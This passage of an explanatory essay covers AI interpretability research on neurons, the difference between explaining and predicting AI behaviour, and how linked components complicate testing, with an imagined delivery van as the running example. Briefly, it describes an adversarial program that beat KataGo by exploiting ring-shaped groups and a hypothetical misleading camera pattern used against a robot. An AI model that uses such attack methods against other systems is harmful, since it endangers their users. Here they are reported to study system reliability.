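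Some networks also fall between her two categories. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the circuit, or group of connected parts, that did each of several simple tasks. Many of these parts matched ordinary concepts. The researchers designed the networks to be readable, but they still had to work out the explanations after training.

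Rudin's argument about imitations does not apply to an explanation that describes the network's own parts, because such an explanation is not a second model standing in for the first. It can still be incomplete or mistaken. Researchers can give one only if they can make sense of the parts, and new evidence appeared in late 2026 on whether they can.

### When the tools improve

An artificial neuron combines many inputs into one number, its activation. Researchers had long thought that single neurons made poor units of explanation, because many responded to apparently unrelated things. The leading theory, superposition, was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often trained and studied a second model that approximated the network but represented its concepts separately. As with other imitations, an explanation of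 the second model may not be true of the original.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for this view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

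The essay's headline figures are harder to interpret because the tools improved and the models changed between the two studies behind them. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Changes to a network can make a large difference by themselves. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

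*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it re-examines an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without altering its training. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, studied what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron fires for seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of the neuron did not mention "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

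The model had not changed, but researchers could now explain more of it, partly because they were asking a different question. The "John" neuron does two unrelated things when judged by what makes it fire, but only one when judged by what it contributes. This is therefore also another example of a system that looks opaque in one respect and readable in another.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are good enough to predict the neurons' activity. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom contains whatever the neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from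 the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

Other researchers doubt that the findings mean as much as Cammarata suggests. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes his claim. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, though he said this before the November experiments. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

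Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This does not necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neuron poles with one main job, not the share of the model's workings that anyone understands. Cammarata himself warns against relying too heavily on a single "cleanliness" score.

### What the neurons do together

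Small groups of neurons can explain some simple behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a grammar task to about 100 neurons that control how the model performs it. But the number of neurons involved in ordinary predictions grows with the model. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss when testing 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each neuron in a larger model may be easy to describe, but an explanation of a single token has to include many more of them.

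Explaining a model's answers one neuron at a time works particularly poorly for facts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. If a researcher applies Vaassen's test to each neuron, changing it and leaving the rest alone, the answer will usually stay the same. Each neuron will therefore seem to explain very little, even though together they produce the answer.

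Readable neurons are useful even without a full account of how they combine. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to steer models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, perhaps because harm often depends on a combination of signals. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed both to break models into understandable components and to describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

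If the van's engineers could label every neuron that responded to the plastic sheet, they might find one for upright outlines, one for folds of cloth and one for pale patches at head height. They would then know much more about the detector, but to explain why it reported a pedestrian, they would still have to show how these signals together outweighed the ones for litter and empty road. That depends on the connections between the neurons as well as on what each one represents.

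## Why an explainable system can be unpredictable, and an opaque one predictable

If engineers worked out how the detector's neurons combined to report a pedestrian, they could explain a past stop but might still be unable to predict the next one. People often treat explaining and predicting as the same ability. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned prediction without being prompted. The sample is small, and the answers are evidence only of how people talk about AI.

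### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements for military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow the reasons for what it does. Understandability is close to what explainability means here. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) adds that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because both depend on who is using the system and where.

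Holland Michel also separates a machine's technical predictability from its operational predictability. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. It may respond to every obstacle just as its makers intended, but its operators don't know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot say in advance which way it will turn. One way to write the difference is to split the chance of an action A on a future trip into two parts:

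P(A) = Σ P(s) × P(A | s)

The sum runs over every situation s that the machine might meet. P(s) is the chance of meeting that situation, and P(A | s) is the chance that the machine does A in it. If the van comes across loose plastic on one trip in 500 and stops for it 40% of the time, loose plastic will stop the van on about one trip in 1,250. Engineers can improve their estimate of the 40% by studying the van, but the one in 500 depends mostly on the town's building sites.

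Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that people should ask only what a machine will do given various inputs, since commanders cannot say exactly what a human soldier will do in unknown tunnels either. That is a fair way to judge the machine, but how predictable it is when its inputs are unknown also matters to the people around it.

Crossing explainability with predictability gives four cases.

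| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainable** | A thermostat | The rule x → 4x(1 − x), repeated many times |
| **Opaque** | The results of a strong chess program | A language-model agent's response to an unusual request |

A thermostat set to 20°C might turn the heating on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. This rule explains every time the heating turns on or off and lets us predict the next time it will, though we can't predict the exact minute without knowing the weather.

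### A known rule with unpredictable results

Biologists use rules such as 4x(1 − x) as simple models of an animal population. Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and the formula gives next year's x. The population grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded. If x starts at 0.3, the next four values are 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.994 and about 0.022. This one-line rule fully explains every value. For example, the population fell to 0.022 because it had reached 0.994 the year before.

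Prediction is difficult because nobody can measure the starting value exactly. Each step multiplies a small error in x by about |4 − 8x|, the steepness of the rule's curve at that point. From 0.3, the first four multipliers are 1.6, 2.72, 0.30 and 3.95, so errors sometimes shrink. But over a long run, for almost every starting value, they double on average at each step. After n steps, an initial error ε grows to roughly ε × 2ⁿ. If somebody measures x to within 10⁻¹⁰, the error after 33 steps is about 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86, which is nearly the whole range, and the forecast is useless. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten steps.

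Mathematicians describe this growth with the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is the long-run average of the logarithm of the multiplier:

λ = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) × [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|]

Here f is the rule and f′ is its slope. For this rule, the exponent λ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. When the exponent is negative, small errors shrink, as they do when the van's motor controller corrects its speed. A positive exponent in a system whose values stay within fixed limits is the usual sign of chaos. When the exponent is positive, a forecast remains useful for about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε) steps, where Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate.

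The rule x → 4x(1 − x) is unpredictable over many steps even though it has an exact solution. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle, and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ₀). This solution removes what Humphreys called essential opacity, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can check it, but each step also doubles any error in the angle. The rule has only one variable, so its unpredictability cannot come from links between components.

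### Behaviour that only a simulation reveals

Some systems are hard to forecast even for someone who knows the starting state perfectly. The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) called a system's large-scale behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions but people can derive it only by simulating the system. The ordinary sense of emergent behaviour is broader and also includes some behaviour that people can work out without a simulation.

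The standard example of an explainable but unpredictable system is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps producing new shapes for 1,103 steps before it settles into shapes that stay still or repeat. People found that number by running the game, and nobody knows how to work it out from the five cells without doing so.

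It is hard to show that simulation is the only way to get a result, since somebody may find a shortcut later. The sine formula is such a shortcut for the population rule, which seems to need step-by-step calculation. Weak emergence also limits forecasting less than chaos does. The R-pentomino takes exactly the same 1,103 steps on every run, so anyone with a fast enough computer and the right starting state can always look ahead. An engineer can do the same with a copy of the van's planner if she knows what the van is about to encounter.

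Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what anyone can work out from a program's code, even when all of it is public. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine correctly whether it will ever send a brake command. To find out whether a given program ever finishes, someone could block its output, add a last line that brakes, and run the checker on the altered program, which brakes exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Rice showed that no such checker can exist for any property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have.

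The theorem rules out a single method that works on every possible program, but it doesn't mean that software can't be predicted. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular planner always brakes for pedestrians, and they can write a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". They can also find out whether the planner will brake within its next thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a van's computer has a finite amount.

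### Opaque systems with predictable results

In 2018, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero, its program that taught itself chess with a neural network, and Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Spectators could not have predicted most of its moves, and nobody could have explained them from the network's weights. But anyone who had seen the first few hundred games could have forecast the overall result of the next few hundred fairly well.

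Chess ratings can be used to forecast a player's expected score without any information about how the player thinks. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, or about 91% when d is 400.

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a proof that the moves of a superior intelligence must be unpredictable. If a person could predict every decision of a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which is a contradiction. People could still know the system's goal and forecast the outcome under this argument, as they can with AlphaZero. But the proof only rules out predicting every decision, so predicting most of them may still be possible. It also doesn't account for predicting a system by running a copy of it. A beginner with AlphaZero on a laptop can predict the moves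 of another AlphaZero with the same settings reasonably well without understanding any of them.

Language models are another example. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076). Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 16%, provided that the training data and computing power also increase enough. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately, before training had finished, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If Søgaard is right that size is enough to make a model opaque, then GPT-4 was more opaque than those small models, but its average error was still predictable. Such forecasts hold only while the training method stays much the same, and they can't be used to tell which questions the new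 model will get right.

A model's individual answers can be both opaque and unpredictable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems for armed forces, because the first makes a system hard to verify and the second makes its failures hard to diagnose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a "predictability problem" for language models that persists even when they work as designed, and attributes it to the randomness of their training. This randomness explains why the makers could not foresee exactly which model they would get, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. After that, the model's answers are still unpredictable because users can type an unlimited variety of requests and most chatbots choose their words partly at random.

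### The level of detail

The same system can be predictable at one level of detail and unpredictable at another. Nobody can predict whether the population in the model will be high or low in year 100, but over many years it will spend about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9 and only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. These shares are the same for almost every starting value, so the errors that ruin a single-year forecast don't affect them.

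Trusilo, in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, describes a similar possibility for drone swarms, where coordination may make each drone less predictable but the swarm more reliable at completing its task. He concludes that people who disagree about whether a swarm is acceptable may both be right, because one is judging the individual drones and the other the whole swarm. He gives no measurements, so how often this happens with real swarms is an open question.

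A coarse forecast is not always enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. A commander might know that 98% of strikes will hit military vehicles but be unable to predict whether the weapon will strike the bus on the road ahead. A delivery company, by contrast, may only need to know how many false stops its vans will make in a month.

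Even that average can be misleading, because averages are easiest to forecast when errors are independent. Suppose each of 500 vans has a 1% chance of a false stop on any day. If the stops are independent, the company can expect about five a day and will rarely see more than ten. But the vans all have the same detector, so a gale that blows plastic across the town might stop 60 of them in one evening. The long-run average would be the same as if the stops were independent, but the company's worst days would be far worse.

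### Wood's case for opaque systems

Wood argues that armed forces can responsibly use an opaque system if they have established how reliably it behaves. He begins with weapons that contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. A soldier needs to know when such a weapon works and when it doesn't, but doesn't need to know why. Wood thinks much the same is true of an opaque system that its makers have trained and tested in a wide range of conditions. It will be generally predictable, though it can still behave unexpectedly.

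People already work with partners that are opaque but predictable. Nobody can read a combat assault dog's mind, but its handler can usually tell what it will do. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general but be worse at predicting this one. Wood therefore wants each system to have a dedicated handler who has trained with it, rather than a "user" with general training who relies on the system's explanations.

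Wood thinks that explanations can do harm by making people believe that anyone can operate the system. They can also be uninformative. As an example, he borrows two heatmaps from Rudin that mark the parts of a dog photograph an image classifier relied on. One is supposed to show evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, but they look almost the same. Wood also points to the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor communication, not a lack of understanding of how the system worked.

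He assumes that the system does not go on learning in use, and he accepts that explanations are valuable to engineers who design systems or look for faults. In later work he gives more weight to the risks. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that opacity makes behaviour harder to predict and some errors harder to rule out. If an opaque program wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, a guard who checks the video can correct the mistake, but nobody can correct it if the program controls a weapon beyond radio range.

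Reliability at one task may also be weak evidence of reliability at others. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) describes a weapon that finds and hits enemy vehicles capably and reliably but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby.

The comparison with dogs supports the argument less than it seems to. Wood describes six ways his dog, Buddy, sniffs. Buddy may be looking for a place to go to the bathroom, for instance, or know there is food nearby, or want to roll in something disgusting. Wood can predict what Buddy will do next because he recognises why Buddy is sniffing. He couldn't describe the neurons involved, and he admits that he picks up cues he can't put into words, but he has a rough explanation in terms of what dogs want. The van's engineers had no comparable explanation for the detector, which is why the plastic sheet surprised them.

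### What tests leave out

The main reply to Wood is that tests support forecasts only for conditions like those tested. If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the van's makers could conclude that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But the calculation assumes that each situation s occurs as often on the road as it did in the tests. If all 3,000 runs took place on calm days, they are very weak evidence of how the van would perform in a gale.

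*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that war makes the problem worse, since enemies and harsh surroundings interfere with the data a system collects. Commanders can be sure that failures will happen but can't predict what they will be.

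KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, and its record against ordinary opponents gave people good reason to expect it to keep winning. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained another program to find its weaknesses. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by causing KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones. Human experts then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and the same method worked on other strong Go programs. Thousands of ordinary games had not revealed the weakness, but once people had a rough explanation of it, they could predict losses in new games.

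A true explanation of the van's detector could be useful in the same way. If engineers established that it reports a pedestrian whenever it sees a pale, upright shape of about human height, they could predict before winter that the van would stop for snowmen. A plausible but false explanation might be worse than none, and even a true one does not always make prediction possible, as the population rule shows.

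Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, apply this reasoning to weapons on behalf of the campaign group Article 36. They want users to be able to say beforehand which external conditions will make a system apply force, though they don't expect soldiers to read code. The user of a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks may be able to say only that it attacks whatever it classifies as a tank, which Moyes does not consider a real explanation. Article 36 wants a ban on systems that users cannot understand well enough to predict their effects.

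Wood argues that an advance list of everything that might influence an opaque system would be either too long to use or incomplete. This is a strong objection to explaining every possible decision beforehand. It is a weaker objection to asking for general conditions, such as "pale, upright and about human height", which can be short even when the network is enormous. Researchers have to find out case by case whether such short conditions exist for a particular network.

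In practice, both sides would restrict where and when people use these systems. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability should limit how, when and where armed forces use such weapons, but does not justify a blanket ban. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* likewise notes that limits on a system's task, surroundings and operating time can make the consequences of using it more predictable. The delivery company could keep its vans in the depot on windy days, so that real trips were more like the tested ones. But it would first have to know that the problem was wind rather than rain, dusk or the colour of the road. It could not learn this from the log of a single stop, so it would need at least a rough explanation of the detector to choose the right limit.

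## How connecting components multiplies possible behaviours

A rough explanation of the detector would help the delivery company guess when its van will stop for something harmless, but not how long it will stay stopped, because that also depends on the planner's rules and the radio signal. People who say that interconnection makes systems unpredictable usually have such combinations in mind, and their simplest argument is based on how many there are.

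### The counting argument

Suppose each of the van's five components has four states. The radio link, for instance, might be off, slow, normal or overloaded. If any state of one component can occur with any state of the others, the van has 4⁵ = 1,024 joint states. With ten such components, it would have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. The number of pairs of components that engineers could link grows much more slowly, from 10 to 45. In general, n components with s states each have sⁿ joint states and n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

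The argument has four premises:

1. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of components.
2. When components are linked, what one does can depend on the states of the others, so testing each alone does not settle what they will do together.
3. Nobody can test or think through more than a tiny share of the joint states of a large system.
4. A system may behave differently in an untested joint state from how it behaved in the tested ones.

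The conclusion is that linking more components makes a system's behaviour harder to predict, and the arithmetic behind it is correct. If each component has four states, an engineer running one test a second could test all 1,024 joint states of five components in 17 minutes and all 1,048,576 joint states of ten components in about 12 days. Testing twenty components would take about 35,000 years.

The premise that the components are linked is essential. Ten coffee machines in ten different towns, with four states each, have about a million joint states, as many as ten linked components with four states each. But because the machines don't affect each other, an engineer can test each one separately in its four states and know from those 40 tests what they will do in every joint state.

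Suppose she writes a table for each component that lists its next state for every combination of states that can affect it. The table for an unlinked component has four rows. If the component depends on one other, the table has 16 rows, and if it depends on all four others, 1,024. The total for the van's five components is 20 rows with no links, 80 if each depends on one other, and 5,120 if each depends on all the others. The number of joint states is the same in each case, but with more links, more of the differences between those states can affect what a component does next.

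The number of links per component matters more here than the number of components. Tables describing ten components have 640 rows in total if each component depends on two others, and about ten million if each depends on all nine others.

Some links also reduce the number of joint states that occur in practice. For example, the motor controller corrects the van's speed, so the van rarely travels at 40 kilometres an hour when the planner has set a target of 20.

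### Timing and order

A joint state describes the system at one moment and leaves out the order of events, which can change the result. Suppose the remote staff see the plastic sheet on their screen and send a command to release the van just as a child walks into the lane. If the command arrives first, the van starts to move, the tracker reports the child and the planner brakes. If the tracker's report arrives first, the command may cancel the stop for the child, although the staff meant it only for the plastic.

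Five events can happen in 120 orders, and ten events in 3,628,800. Two programs running side by side, with ten steps each, can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) calculates how order affects the size of a small set of image tests. Changing an image's contrast, scale and blur, each at six levels including no change, gives 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of the changes matters.

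Many of these orderings lead to the same result, and engineers can make others harmless, but only once somebody has thought of the problem. For example, if every release command identified the stop it was meant for, the planner could ignore a command about plastic while it was waiting for a child.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Most combinations may not matter. Around 2000, researchers at NIST began counting how many conditions it took to trigger real software failures. A condition might be a setting, or an input such as a file name above a certain length. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) analyses 194 reports of critical bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 reports of bugs in the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) does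 the same for 329 error reports from a large scientific database that NASA was developing. An earlier study covered medical devices that manufacturers recalled because of software faults.

NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* lists these figures alongside others for network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of conditions to occur.

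| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these systems needed more than six conditions. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) reports that, among the medical devices, the failure that needed the most conditions needed four: the device had delivered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer involve three, four or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule.

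If the rule holds, testers can skip most joint states. They can use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors at least once. With n factors of v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, so adding factors requires few extra tests. For the imaginary van with 1,024 joint states, 16 tests can cover every pair of states for every pair of components. Ten such components would have more than a million joint states, but 28 tests are enough to cover the pairs. Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but 13 can cover every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings.

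This seriously weakens the counting argument, because it suggests that the number of joint states is a very poor guide to how hard a system is to test. A possible reason, offered by NIST, is that most decisions in code depend on only one or two variables. Among 7,685 decision points in the software of two aircraft models, 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two, although one depended on 19. This can only be part of the explanation, since most of the systems' failures needed more conditions than a typical decision point checks.

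The figures may also be too optimistic. Bug databases contain only the failures that somebody found and reported, and Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that these may have been the easy ones. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls included enough information to count the conditions that triggered the failure. NIST expects failures that remain after long testing and use to need more conditions, but Kuhn and colleagues were surprised to find that bugs in medical devices already on sale were easier to trigger than bugs in software under development.

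The studies counted conditions rather than components, and a failure that needs few conditions can still involve many components. The van's four-minute stop needed only a sheet of plastic and a weak signal, but it involved all five components. A tester can reproduce the stop with those two conditions, but an engineer who wants to know why it happened has to trace it through all five components.

Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have few possible values. The van's software meets neither condition. The closest example to an autonomous system in this literature is the Remote Agent, which planned and carried out operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Testing all pairs of input values found more than 80% of the flaws in its planning, but only about half of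 the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

A covering array also doesn't specify what the system should do in each test, so somebody must work that out separately. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that there is no guarantee of finding every defect, but reports that in several studies, covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

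### Learned components

Even the partial explanation for the interaction rule does not apply to neural networks. NIST points out that their behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data, not on the decisions that programmers write into conventional software. The van's detector calculates its label from the whole image, so it has no decision point that checks only one or two pixels.

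It is also unclear what to count as a condition. Testing every pair of pixels would teach testers little, so they usually count disturbances that people can name, such as fog or blur. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, shows that this choice affects which combinations get tested. If testers treat the change to the picture as one factor and the change to the question as another, they have to try every picture change with every question change to cover all pairs. If they split each change into its type and its strength, they can cover all pairs of the new factors with fewer tests, but those tests leave out some combinations of picture change and question change.

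Arif and colleagues tested whether the effects of simple disturbances can predict the effects of complicated ones. If a model is right 90% of the time under blur alone and 80% of the time under a change of scale alone, it should be right 72% of the time under both, provided their effects are independent. Often the effects are not independent. For example, a model that finds lane markings may cope with fog and motion blur separately but fail when both occur.

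The researchers therefore trained a second model on the results of tests with one or two disturbances and used it to predict the results with three or four. They tried this on four image models, including one that finds objects in street scenes and one that reads traffic signs, and on one language model. The predicted average accuracy was within about 7 percentage points of the true figure. In the three-disturbance experiments, more than 90% of the predictions for individual combinations were within 10 points.

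This is encouraging evidence that something like the interaction rule holds for the average accuracy of some learned components. It does not show that any particular mistake has only a few causes, since a model can get the same share of images wrong for different reasons. The tests also cover only the disturbances that users choose, and few users would have thought to include plastic sheeting that flaps like a coat. The experiments tested each model alone, not linked to others.

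### Functions that are safe alone

Components can also conflict even when each works as intended. When one function of a system changes what another does, engineers call this a feature interaction. Some interactions are useful, but others are dangerous.

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, studied a partly self-driving system from the company IEE. It had four functions:

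- Cruise control kept a safe distance from the car in front.
- Traffic sign recognition made the car obey signs.
- Pedestrian protection braked for people.
- Emergency braking braked for other objects.

All four components could send commands to the brakes and the throttle, sometimes at the same moment. If the car in front speeds up to get through a changing traffic light, cruise control may send a command to accelerate while sign recognition sends one to brake. A further component used priority rules to select which command reached the brakes. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about, so the researchers had two versions to test.

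The researchers ran both versions in a driving simulator with one car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. A search program varied the starting positions, the speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the fog's thickness, and kept changing the scenarios that came closest to causing a failure. A scenario counted as an interaction failure only if the complete system broke a safety requirement that the responsible function, running alone, would have met.

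After 12 hours, the search had found an average of 5.9 such failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. The researchers also tried a search designed only to run every branch of the code that applied the priority rules. It ran every branch but found an average of 0.4 and 1.8 failures. Adding the goal of breaking safety requirements raised the averages to 2.1 and 2.8. The full search did best because it also looked for moments when one function unsafely overrode another.

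The researchers showed four of the failures, chosen at random, to the IEE engineers who had built the system. The engineers had not known about any of them, but agreed that the interactions had caused them, not a fault in any single function. They could also see how to change the priority rules to prevent them. The failures were therefore easy to explain once found, even though the engineers had not predicted them.

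The failures were hard to find because whether two functions conflicted depended on exact distances and speeds, which can take any value within a range. The number of components was not the main difficulty, since four functions form only six pairs. The study covers two versions of one system in a simplified simulation, so it does not show how often such conflicts occur on real roads. It does show that engineers who look specifically for interactions can find many of them in half a day of computing. Repairing them automatically is harder, and *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* observes that most work on automatic repair has dealt with bugs in individual programs.

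### Improvements that make the whole worse

When components depend on each other, improving one of them can make the whole system worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a widely read Google paper on maintaining learned software, sums up this problem as "changing anything changes everything". In one of its examples, a model learns to correct the output of another, and making the original model more accurate can then make the pair less accurate.

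Suppose the van's detector always reports objects as one metre closer than they are, and the planner's engineers have compensated by adding a metre. If a new detector reported distances correctly, the van would stop a metre too late. The obvious remedy is to adjust the planner again.

In *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Ruihan Wu and colleagues found that improving one learned model could make a system worse, even after they retrained the models that used its output. They called these changes self-defeating improvements and observed them in a realistic system that used a pair of cameras to detect cars and pedestrians.

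This could happen in the van. The old detector is wrong by exactly one metre every time, so the planner can correct it perfectly. Suppose a new detector is wrong by only half a metre, but sometimes too near and sometimes too far, unpredictably. It is twice as accurate by the usual measure, but the planner cannot correct its errors. The van now misjudges distances by half a metre, whereas before it judged them correctly.

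Separate teams can miss problems of this kind even if each does its job properly. The US defence department's *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* gives a hypothetical example. One team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews because neither considers that an attacker could make it move dangerously by putting a misleading pattern in front of its camera.

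### Designing parts that can be checked separately

Engineers can change how a system's parts are linked. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that complex systems, both natural and artificial, tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups and affect each other strongly within a group but only weakly across groups.

Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. One can therefore predict how temperatures in a room will change over a few minutes while ignoring the other rooms. Predicting them over a day requires only the average temperature of each of the other rooms, not the temperature of every cubicle.

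Suppose ten components with four states each form two groups of five. If the groups are entirely separate, an engineer has two sets of 1,024 joint states to examine instead of one set of 1,048,576. If a weak link connects the groups, the results of examining them separately will be approximately right for a while.

However, the strength of a link can change. The remote staff and the van's planner are loosely coupled for most of the day, so an engineer could reasonably leave the staff out of her model of how the van drives. But when the van stopped for the plastic that evening, the planner did nothing until the staff replied, so how long the street was blocked depended on them. An engineer who had grouped the components by how they interact on an ordinary afternoon would have wrongly separated the staff from the planner for that evening.

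Contracts are a stricter way of separating components. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. Computer scientists write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that component M guarantees G whenever assumption A holds. If the guarantee of one component is the assumption of the next, the two contracts combine:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨C⟩ together give ⟨A⟩ M₁ with M₂ ⟨C⟩

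For the van, A might be that the road is free of ice, B that the motor controller can stop the van within six metres, and C that the van never hits a parked car that the tracker has reported in time. One team can verify that the controller achieves B on any road without ice, and another can verify that the planner achieves C with any controller that achieves B. Neither team has to examine the joint states of the two components. If a supplier later replaces the controller, engineers only need to recheck the controller's contract.

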